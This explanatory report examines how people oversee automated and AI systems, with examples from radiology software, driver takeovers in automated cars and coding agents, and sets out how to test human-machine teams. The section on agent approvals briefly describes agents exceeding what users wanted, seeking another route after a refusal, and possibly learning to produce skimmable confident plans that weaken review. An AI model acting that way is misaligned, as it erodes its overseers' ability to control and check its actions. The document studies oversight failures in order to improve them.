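| Available information | The worklist shows which scans the software could not process | The software skips those scans without a message |
| Detectable information | A skipped scan has a large label | The label is one of 20 small icons |
| Interpretable information | Radiologists know what a score of 90 per cent means | Each radiologist guesses |
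| A capable person | The radiologist has the skill, authority and willingness to overrule the software | A trainee needs a senior doctor's permission at 3 a.m. |
| A feasible action | One click moves a scan to the top of the queue | The wrong report has already reached the ward |

A single failure in the last column can make the operator's whole role ineffective. For example, a clearer label doesn't help a trainee who isn't allowed to act on it.

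### Three goals and three layers

The framework describes three increasingly demanding goals for the operator. The first is a safe handover. The second is error detection, in which the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the person and machine together do better than either would alone.

A designer needs to know which goal the operator's role serves. A driver who takes over needs time and a clear view of the road, but doesn't need to have judged every earlier decision the car made. A radiologist looking for missed bleeds needs to form an opinion without the software's influence. To achieve synergy, where the two together do better than either would separately, the radiologist must also avoid overriding the software's correct answers. The combinations of people and AI that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed usually fell short of synergy,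 so nobody should assume it in a safety analysis.

The framework also separates three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. In the systemic layer, someone such as a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients and can have the system retrained or restricted. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

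The systemic layer can catch failures that are almost invisible to one operator. Suppose radiologists normally disagree with the software on 4 per cent of scans, and a fault doubles that rate. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a week will see about four disagreements instead of two, but four or more would also occur by chance in about one in seven weeks without the fault. A safety officer who tracks 1,000 scans a week will see about 80 instead of 40, an increase that would almost never occur by chance. In the heart-sound experiment, nobody was counting disagreements for the physicians who failed to notice that the AI's performance was collapsing.

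More layers of oversight can also mean that nobody feels responsible. When researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they wrote down who did what and found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

### Dividing the work and protecting the person who stops it

People add most where they have information the machine lacks. The head-scan software uses little besides the images, while the radiologist can find out that the patient fell yesterday and takes blood thinners. Combining that history with the software's findings is a better job for the radiologist than searching the same images again. Radiologists should also do some reading manually to preserve their skill. A department could have each radiologist read one list a week unaided and run the software afterwards as a check, so that patients still benefit from it.

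The designer then chooses what the operator sees first. If the scan opens with the software's overlay on it, the radiologist has no chance to form an opinion before seeing the software's. Hiding the overlay for the first look adds a few seconds, and trials are needed to find out whether it prevents errors.

An AI system's uncertainty is most useful when it is shown in a form that changes what the operator does. A busy radiologist who sees a score of 87 per cent still has to work out how much checking the scan needs. The message "Unusual scan, read without AI" is clearer, but it hides the threshold the designer chose for calling a scan unusual, so someone has to check that threshold against real cases.

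The number of systems one person can watch depends on how long each can wait. An operator who helps a fleet of driverless taxis by remote control might get ten requests an hour, each taking three minutes, and so be busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random, about half will have to wait. That is acceptable if a waiting taxi can stop safely by itself. If it needs an answer within seconds, one operator isn't enough, even though they are free half the time.

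Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system without being penalised. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop it, but a radiologist who would lose an hour's work by using it will hesitate. An employer can lower the person's targets to allow for the lost time and treat a mistaken stop like a false fire alarm, as a nuisance that nobody is punished for.

Operators also need to see that their interventions matter. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and sharing cases with other tutors created a sense of community, but the tutors still couldn't tell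 whether they were having an effect. An interface could have shown them little, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. With eight people and fairly low stakes, the study provides little evidence of how common the problem is, but a hospital that never tells radiologists what happened to their error reports could easily have it.

### Seven seconds at 110 km/h

A car at 110 km/h covers 30.6 metres a second, so a driver who needs 7 seconds to regain control travels about 214 metres in that time. Braking hard on a dry road takes another 67 metres. So the car must alert the driver to take over at least 281 metres before a stationary obstacle.

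The car can reduce that distance by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment it alerts the driver, it will be doing about 60 km/h when the driver takes over. The whole stop then takes about 185 metres.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers in cars that drive themselves but rely on a driver as backup. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 results that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

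Researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds' warning, which is well above the average takeover time, but some drivers take much longer than average. If takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds and follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, about 3 per cent of drivers will still not have reacted after 7 seconds.

Drivers also need time after they first react to finish taking over. In one study that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least 4 seconds between their first action and the hazard to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. With 7 seconds' warning, about a third of the drivers in the example would have less than 4 seconds left after their first action.

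Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its particular driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. If a request comes very early, the driver may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. The standards bodies SAE and ISO call for "sufficient warning time" without giving a figure, according to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*.

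Giving the driver more information also does not always help. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews studies in which drivers with better situation awareness were not reliably faster or safer at taking over, and mental stress made takeovers worse. A screen full of details at the moment of handover could add to that stress.

Much of this evidence comes from simulators, but Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, who supervised while their cars controlled steering and speed. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds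 after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

That doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. People take over because the gap is shrinking, and it goes on shrinking until the brakes take effect, whoever is in control. The finding does suggest that danger often peaks just after a handover, so a car should keep its automatic emergency braking on throughout. (The recordings come from people who had fitted their cars with openpilot, an add-on driving system, and they may be more attentive to automation than most drivers.)

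### The Uber operator in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 left its operator very little time to take over. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour (72 km/h) at night in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking at that point and relied on the operator to act.

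The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But a safe role can't depend on one person never looking away when they rarely have to intervene. Uber had removed the second operator who used to share the work, switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what its operators were doing.

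The operator could not have served as a last-second backup, because the 1.2 seconds that remained were less than half the average takeover time in the studies Liang and colleagues cite. An alert at first detection might have worked, because the car was still more than 100 metres from the pedestrian. An average driver would have covered about 55 metres before reacting and 29 more while braking hard. However, the software hadn't yet identified the pedestrian, and alerts for every unidentified object might have taught the operator to ignore all alerts.

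After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention live and made Volvo's automatic braking available during tests. All three changes protect against an operator's lapse instead of just forbidding it. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, although she had also been watching television.

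### Trials of ways to help the operator

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, reports the most encouraging recent result. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

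The ratings averaged the judgements of three AI models from different families, so they gave the physicians new evidence about each case as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial can't separate the two effects. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If an unusual disease looks like a common one, all the models may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the physician less careful.

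The evidence for asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer is weaker. This brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment, and it did no better than showing the AI's answer first in a trial of a more elaborate system. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answers first. The system then set out where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

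The physicians who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 points higher than the second. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so neither group clearly did better than it.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared samples of its supposedly independent answers from the two groups. When the physician had gone first, the samples included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, but in only 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions must therefore hide the physician's answer from the AI as well.

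Explanations seem to work better when people also learn the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), although the 95 per cent interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). People who never see the outcomes can't learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, so they can only judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

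This is tentative, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes and none of those 10 assigned it at random. Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital, where a different doctor may discover a missed bleed weeks later. A department could send each radiologist a monthly set of cases with confirmed diagnoses. The set should include some cases on which the radiologist and the software agreed, so that it can reveal errors they both made.

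### Why the trials disagree

A remedy's success in a trial depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a remedy makes people stick to their own answer more often when they disagree with the AI on a yes-or-no question. Let *w* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong. In 100 disagreements where people now keep their answer instead of switching, they gain 100*w* correct answers and lose 100(1 − *w*). The net gain is

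100(2*w* − 1),

which is positive only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. If *w* is 75 per cent, people gain 50 correct answers. If it is 30 per cent, they lose 40.

Everett and colleagues' AI scored higher than the physicians, so it was probably right in most disagreements, and physicians who followed it more closely would tend to do better. In the traffic-light trial, half of the recommendations contained errors, so resisting the advice was far more useful. A remedy that makes people resist all AI advice more could therefore do badly in the first trial and well in the second. The coloured ratings have an advantage because they show people when to resist.

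The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined lasted one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no outcomes shown, so it couldn't detect benefits of explanations or feedback that depend on learning. A designer therefore needs trials with planted errors to find out whether people resist wrong advice, trials with the system's ordinary output to measure the downsides of that resistance, and enough sessions for people to improve.

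### Approving what a software agent does

An AI agent that writes code or manages files may ask its user for permission dozens of times an hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current designs weaken oversight because users have to do their own task while checking the agent's plan, approving its actions and foreseeing what could go wrong. Users can't keep up and begin to approve by habit. They also lose practice at the work they have to judge, which is Bainbridge's irony. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken the checking further.

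The evidence for habitual approval is good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

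An automatic check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding them to the check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Anthropic used the results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and testers with no code of their own at stake may have been less careful than real users. Even if real users caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

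Even careful people can approve actions out of habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). This may be because some people see both more problems and more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent habitual approval.

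Some approval requests don't give users enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script permits whatever code is inside it.

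Mitchell and colleagues' other claims have less support. Their evidence that people lose skill comes largely from other uses of AI, and they present the training loop as a possibility. Users may also adapt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Mitchell and colleagues consider the argument that users will adapt, but respond that agents are harder to learn to supervise than search engines, which only return results for a person to judge. Users could both adapt and lose skill, becoming better at noticing when an agent is going wrong but worse at writing code themselves.

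The obvious first step is to send people fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a model of a reviewer who tires, that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking for approval of fewer. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. A tired user who sees every command stops 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. Suppose a filter instead sends the user only a few commands, including 70 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the user, now fresh, stops 17 per cent of those. The user would then stop about 12 per cent of all dangerous commands, more than twice as many as before but still far too few to rely on.

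Limits on what the agent can do are better because they don't depend on the user's attention. An agent without the password to the customer database can't delete it, however tired its user is. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. It may also look for another route after a refusal, as one user described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). A limit should therefore block the outcome, such as any deletion of customer records, and not just one command that leads to it.

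Batch review suits only work that people can undo, because the user reviews the changes after the agent has made them. The agent finishes a sensible unit of work in a separate copy, then shows the user all the changes at once. The user can see how they fit together and makes one considered decision instead of 50 quick ones. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests they engage more with larger units, though they may reject many plans for reasons of taste. The batches must stay small, because 55 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

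Sampling has the same limitation. A small sample, like the one in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot, will probably miss any given serious error. Sampling belongs in the systemic layer, where it can show that an agent regularly exceeds its instructions.

A reasonable design would use all three. Hard limits would block actions that nobody should approve, the agent would do reversible work in batches, and someone other than the user would review a sample of the logs. A few permitted but irreversible actions, such as large payments, would still need individual approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving that decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the action and isn't judged on output.

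### A requirement that someone can test

"The driver must remain ready to take over" is a poor requirement, because no test could show that a car meets it. A better one states the situation, the people, the time and what happens if they fail:

> When driving itself on a motorway at up to 110 km/h, the car shall ask the driver to take over at least 14 seconds before it reaches a mapped limit of its operating conditions. At least 95 per cent of ordinary licensed drivers who have been watching a film for 30 minutes shall steer or brake within 8 seconds of the request. They shall then stay in lane, with a time to collision above 2 seconds, for 10 seconds. If the driver has not responded after 8 seconds, the car shall stop itself safely before the limit. Automatic emergency braking shall stay on throughout.

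The numbers are only examples, but they are consistent with each other. A driver who responds at the last permitted moment still has 6 seconds before the limit. If nobody responds, the car has 183 metres left and needs 156 metres to stop, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. The film is included because people will watch one if the manufacturer allows it.

A car at 110 km/h travels 428 metres in 14 seconds. A map can show the end of a motorway that far ahead, but a camera may not detect a fallen ladder until the car is much closer. That hazard needs an automatic fail-safe and a separate requirement.

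## Testing people and machine together

Testers can check a requirement that 95 per cent of drivers respond within 8 seconds only by putting drivers in the car. Yet Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the technical product's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits in with its operators. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists human-systems integration, the work of making people and equipment function as one system, among the shortcomings of the US Air Force's testing of AI.

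### Setting up the trial

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) says that AI doesn't change the basic steps of a test, but does change how well the usual techniques work at each step. Testers still identify the tasks, the measurable outcomes and the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, then choose a set of test points that lets them draw conclusions across those conditions.

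Suppose a hospital wants to test an improved version of the head-scan software that gives a wrong answer on 1 per cent of scans. The joint task starts when a scan arrives and ends when a radiologist signs the report. If the hospital defined the task as flagging bleeds, it would test only the software.

The hospital then writes down its pass criteria. It might require radiologists to correct at least 70 per cent of the software's errors and to overturn no more than 0.7 per cent of its correct answers. At those limits, 10,000 scans would produce 30 uncorrected errors and 69 wrongly overturned answers. The joint error rate would be 0.99 per cent, slightly below the software's own 1 per cent.

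It needs both criteria because a radiologist could meet one by overturning everything and the other by overturning nothing, and neither would be useful. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same problem with a detector for chemical attacks. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the device may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it.

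Next the hospital chooses the operators. Drawing them at random from the staff rota, including trainees and the night shift, is better than asking for volunteers, who tend to be people who like new software. The operators should get only the training that ordinary users will get, since the trial also tests the training.

The trial needs three conditions: the radiologist alone, the software alone, and both together. The hospital has to compare the team with each one alone to tell whether the software and the radiologist both improve the result. Each radiologist can read the same scans twice, several weeks apart, once with the software and once without. Half the radiologists start with the software and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Using the same radiologists in both conditions keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, though a radiologist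 may remember a striking scan from the first reading.

When a machine acts continuously, as a car does, testers have a harder time finding out what it would have done alone. Once the driver brakes, nobody can see whether the car would have stopped by itself. Testers can replay the recorded situation in a simulator without the driver's braking, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

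The scenarios must include failures, which can be drawn from the hazard list. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from a diagram of who controls what. Analysts then ask how each action could cause harm if someone omits it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For the radiologist, this produces four scenarios: leaving a wrong report alone, changing a right one, correcting a report after the ward has acted on it, and taking over the queue by hand but giving it back to the software too early.

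The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a case study that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. In some cases, the procedures for handing control between person and machine were ambiguous.

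During the trial, the radiologists shouldn't know which of the software's answers are wrong, and the experts who judge the final reports shouldn't know which ones the software helped with. The hospital should record each radiologist's final answer, how long it took and what was on the screen. It should also analyse each radiologist's results separately, because an average of 50 per cent of errors caught could mean that half of the radiologists catch every error and the other half catch none.

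### What the Pentagon asks testers to do

US defence officials have written more about such tests than most regulators, in four documents that differ in force and scope.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the only binding one of the four. It covers operational tests, which take place under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Each system's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The manual goes further than Directive 3000.09 on operators, but it sets no pass mark, so a test in which users recognised one failure in three could still comply.

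In its advisory guidebook on AI-enabled systems from February 2025, the Department of Defense admits that ways of measuring a human-machine team are still evolving. It also argues that testers can't rely on outcomes alone, because tests cover too few situations and a good result can follow from a bad decision.

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues made a similar argument in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021). In their example of a rescue team, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot carries them out and a medic treats them. The mission could succeed even if the drone skipped half of the building, provided nobody was in that half. They therefore recommend measuring the team's capabilities and how its members interact, as well as the result. These measures help to explain a failure, but it is harder to say how much "team cohesion" is enough.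 Deliberately introducing a failure during a test avoids part of this problem, because it shows directly whether anyone was checking.

The February guidebook also summarises the 2024 framework on human-systems integration from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO. The framework sets out 13 concepts to test, from users' knowledge of the system's limits to their workload when things go wrong. Testers should assess training on representative users and avoid unusually good "golden" crews. They should also leave time for free play, in which users do as they like, so that unplanned behaviour can appear. CDAO found no ready-made measurements for two of the concepts, explanations and unplanned behaviour.

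In its September 2025 guidebook on machines that act physically and independently, the Department of Defense recommends different tests for different human roles. With a human in the loop, testers should concentrate on whether the interface communicates the machine's recommendation well enough for the person to make an informed decision. With a human on the loop, they should check whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. Testers should add failures in which the machine raises no alert, because a person on the loop is most likely to miss those.

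The same guidebook recommends using the proficiency standards for trained operators as a benchmark for the machine. That comparison is useful for deciding whether a machine can replace a person, but it doesn't show how well the two work together, so it can't substitute for the third condition in the hospital's trial.

These documents give little specific guidance on language models that advise people, such as a chatbot for a staff officer, although automation bias is best documented in systems that give advice. The manual excludes generative AI, the September guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act, and the February guidebook leaves the details of generative AI to a later edition. New tools might help. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the Pentagon has asked companies for software that can evaluate AI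 models with a person in the loop and keep monitoring them.

### Measures and their weaknesses

Four measures come directly from what operators do.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | Wrong final answers as a share of all answers | Counts a trivial error the same as a fatal one |
| Share of errors caught | Machine errors the operator corrects, as a share of all machine errors | Depends on how easy the errors in the test are to spot |
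| Wrongful overrides | Correct outputs the operator overturns, as a share of all correct outputs | Usually rare, so it takes many cases to measure |
| Time to intervene | Time from the start of the error to the operator's first effective action | An average leaves out the people who never act |

The average time to intervene leaves out operators who never act. If eight of ten operators act after an average of 5 seconds and the other two do nothing, the average is still 5 seconds. Testers should report the share of operators who acted in time to help, which in this example is at most 80 per cent.

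Other measures help explain these results. The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. A radiologist supervising the queue might have to say which scans the software has skipped, which patient is in most danger from the delay, and which scan will be overdue in ten minutes. The testers then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

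Unlike asking people how aware they feel, SAGAT gives testers answers they can check. But it needs a simulation they can stop, and operators soon learn what to memorise. It can also underrate someone who doesn't remember a number but knows where to find it. Small trials give imprecise results. With 12 operators and four freezes each, an average score of 50 per cent on one question has a margin of error of at least 14 percentage points either way. In its framework, CDAO recommends measuring situation awareness by more than self-report, but advises testers not to promise this unless they have the resources.

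Testers commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. If an operator rates mental demand at 80 and chooses it in five pairs, it adds 80 × 5/15, or about 27 points, to the total workload score.

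No particular workload score means that a person is overloaded. Operators give their ratings afterwards, so the score for a quiet hour may not show two frantic minutes within it. A low score can come from a well-designed job or from an operator who has stopped checking. Workload scores are most useful for comparing two designs on the same task, alongside the share of errors caught.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute for reliance

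Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about a system, such as that it is reliable. A widely used one, published by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000, has 12 statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. Questionnaires are cheap and can reveal why staff avoid a system. But a person can trust a system the right amount overall and still accept its wrong answers.

Trust ratings and overall acceptance rates can hide large differences in how many of a machine's errors people catch. For example, two radiologists might both rate their trust in scan software at six out of seven, when the software is right 99 per cent of the time. The first accepts every answer and so catches none of the errors. The second accepts 99.6 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. This radiologist catches 80 per cent of the errors but still accepts 98.8 per cent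 of all answers.

According to the February guidebook, the Department of Defense considers trust properly calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its performance. This definition is too weak if it requires only that the averages match. A radiologist who rejected 1 per cent of the software's answers at random would match its 1 per cent error rate, but in 10,000 scans would reject 99 correct answers and catch only one of the 100 errors.

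The guidebook's advice to compare trust with performance across different conditions is better. The comparison can show, for example, whether people rely on the software less when scans are blurred and it makes more mistakes. Testers still need to know which outputs people accepted, and the interviews after the knee study showed that they can't learn this from people's own accounts.

### How many errors a test needs

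A trial with ordinary cases gives very little evidence of whether people catch the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong on 1 per cent of scans, 500 scans will contain about five errors, and there is roughly a one in eight chance that they will contain two or fewer. If radiologists corrected four out of five, the measured rate would be 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 28 to 99 per cent, a range that includes both very poor and excellent checking.

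Testers therefore plant errors, known as seeded errors. The number they need depends on the detection rate they expect, *p*, and the margin of error they can accept, *w*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*².

For an expected rate of 80 per cent and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62 errors. If the measured rate is then 80 per cent, the true rate is probably at least 70 per cent, the hospital's pass mark. If the pass mark had been 80 per cent, the same result would not show whether the true rate met it.

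The formula assumes that every seeded error is a fresh, independent trial, as if 62 different people each faced one. In practice, each operator sees several. A careful person tends to catch most of them and a careless one tends to miss most of them, so ten results from one person contain less information than one result each from ten people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

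1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The test then needs about 117 seeded errors, or 12 operators.

The more operators differ from one another, the more of them the test needs. With 10 errors each, a correlation of 0.3 raises the requirement to 23 operators. Showing each operator more errors helps little. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 10 errors each to 50 would reduce the number of operators needed only from 12 to 8, and no number of errors would bring it below 7. If the budget allows either more operators or more errors, adding operators is usually better.

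Even 12 operators are slightly too few, because 1.96 comes from a formula for large samples. The equivalent formula for small groups gives 15. The errors should also vary between operators, because if all 12 see the same ten, one unusually obvious error will count 12 times.

Measuring wrongful overrides requires a much larger sample. Suppose the hospital expects radiologists to overturn 0.4 per cent of correct answers and wants to show that the rate is below its limit of 0.7 per cent, which requires a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. The same formula gives about 1,700 correct answers, or 142 for each of the 12 radiologists, before any correction for differences between them. A trial that consisted mostly of seeded errors would be quick, but it would include too few correct answers to detect the harm an overcautious radiologist does by overturning them.

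With 10 seeded errors and 142 correct answers each, about one answer in 15 is wrong, so the joint error rate in the trial is much higher than it will be in service. To estimate the service rate, the hospital has to put the two measured rates into the formula with the software's real error rate. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and radiologists catch 80 per cent of errors and overturn 0.4 per cent of correct answers, the joint error rate is 1% × 0.2 + 99% × 0.004, or about 0.6 per cent.

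### Planted errors make people watchful

That estimate assumes radiologists will be as alert in service as they were in the trial, which is doubtful. They saw a wrong answer every 15 scans in the trial but will see one every 100 in service, and Wolfe's search experiments suggest that they will miss a larger share of wrong answers when they are rarer.

The loss could cancel the benefit of the radiologist's review. If the share of errors caught falls from 80 per cent in the trial to 50 per cent in service and wrongful overrides stay the same, the joint error rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. Below about 40 per cent, the radiologist introduces more errors than they remove. A hospital that looked only at its trial results would miss this decline.

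The most direct solution is to make the seeded errors as rare as real ones. If there is one error in every 100 scans, a radiologist who reads 100 scans a shift would need ten shifts to encounter ten errors. Twelve radiologists would read 12,000 scans, which would take 600 hours at three minutes each. Few hospitals would pay for that, but it might be reasonable to require the maker of a product used in hundreds of hospitals to pay.

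A cheaper trial can use long sessions and plant errors at two rates, so that some radiologists see one every 15 scans and others one every 50. If both groups catch about the same share, the estimate for ordinary service is more believable. If the second group does clearly worse, the hospital knows that its main result is too high, but it still has to guess how far the catch rate will fall when only one scan in 100 contains an error.

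The seeded errors also have to resemble the machine's own. The best source is mistakes the software made in earlier tests, including bleeds it failed to flag, because invented errors are often too obvious. Some sessions should also include several errors in a row, because a software fault can produce them and participants in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice when that happened.

Covert checks in live use avoid the artificial setting. For years, airport security software has inserted images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags and told screeners it was a test as soon as they responded. These checks also change the job, because the regular test images give screeners a reason to keep looking. The measured detection rate describes the conditions they work in, but only as long as the airport keeps using the images.

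A hospital could copy this by adding old scans, with the software's wrong answers attached, to a radiologist's ordinary list. The hospital must never hide a correct flag on a current patient's scan, since the patient could die if the radiologist missed the bleed. The computer system has to remove each test report before it reaches a ward, and the hazard list should include the risk that a report gets through. The old scans also take time away from current patients, about 1 per cent of reading time if one scan in every 100 is a test.

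It would be unethical to plant a steering fault in a car on a public road or a false target in a live weapons engagement, so those tests belong in simulators and on closed ranges. Even where covert checks are safe, staff should know in advance that they take place, though not when. If an employer uses the results to punish individuals, colleagues will probably warn each other about the test cases. The September guidebook also mentions data privacy and disruption to operations as drawbacks of testing systems already in service.

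Covert checks are too slow to catch a sudden change, because a radiologist who gets one test scan a month takes ten months to see ten. These checks are better suited to showing a gradual decline across a whole department, such as growing complacency.

### When a good result goes out of date

A trial describes particular people using a particular version of the software for a limited time. Every one of those can differ in service.

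A trial with too many experts can overstate how well people and machine will perform together. If expert radiologists catch 90 per cent of errors and other radiologists catch 60 per cent, a trial with equal numbers of each gives 75 per cent. In a hospital where one radiologist in five is an expert, the true figure would be 66 per cent, below the pass mark. Testers can correct for this by weighting the results to match the hospital's staff, but only if the trial included enough non-experts to measure how well they perform.

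A short trial can overstate or understate how well staff will perform once they are used to new software. New users may check everything because they don't yet trust the software, or make mistakes because they don't yet know the screen. A hospital can repeat the test on the same staff after three and twelve months, with new cases, to see where their performance settles. In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that people often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, and suggests evaluating both the people and the machine after it enters service.

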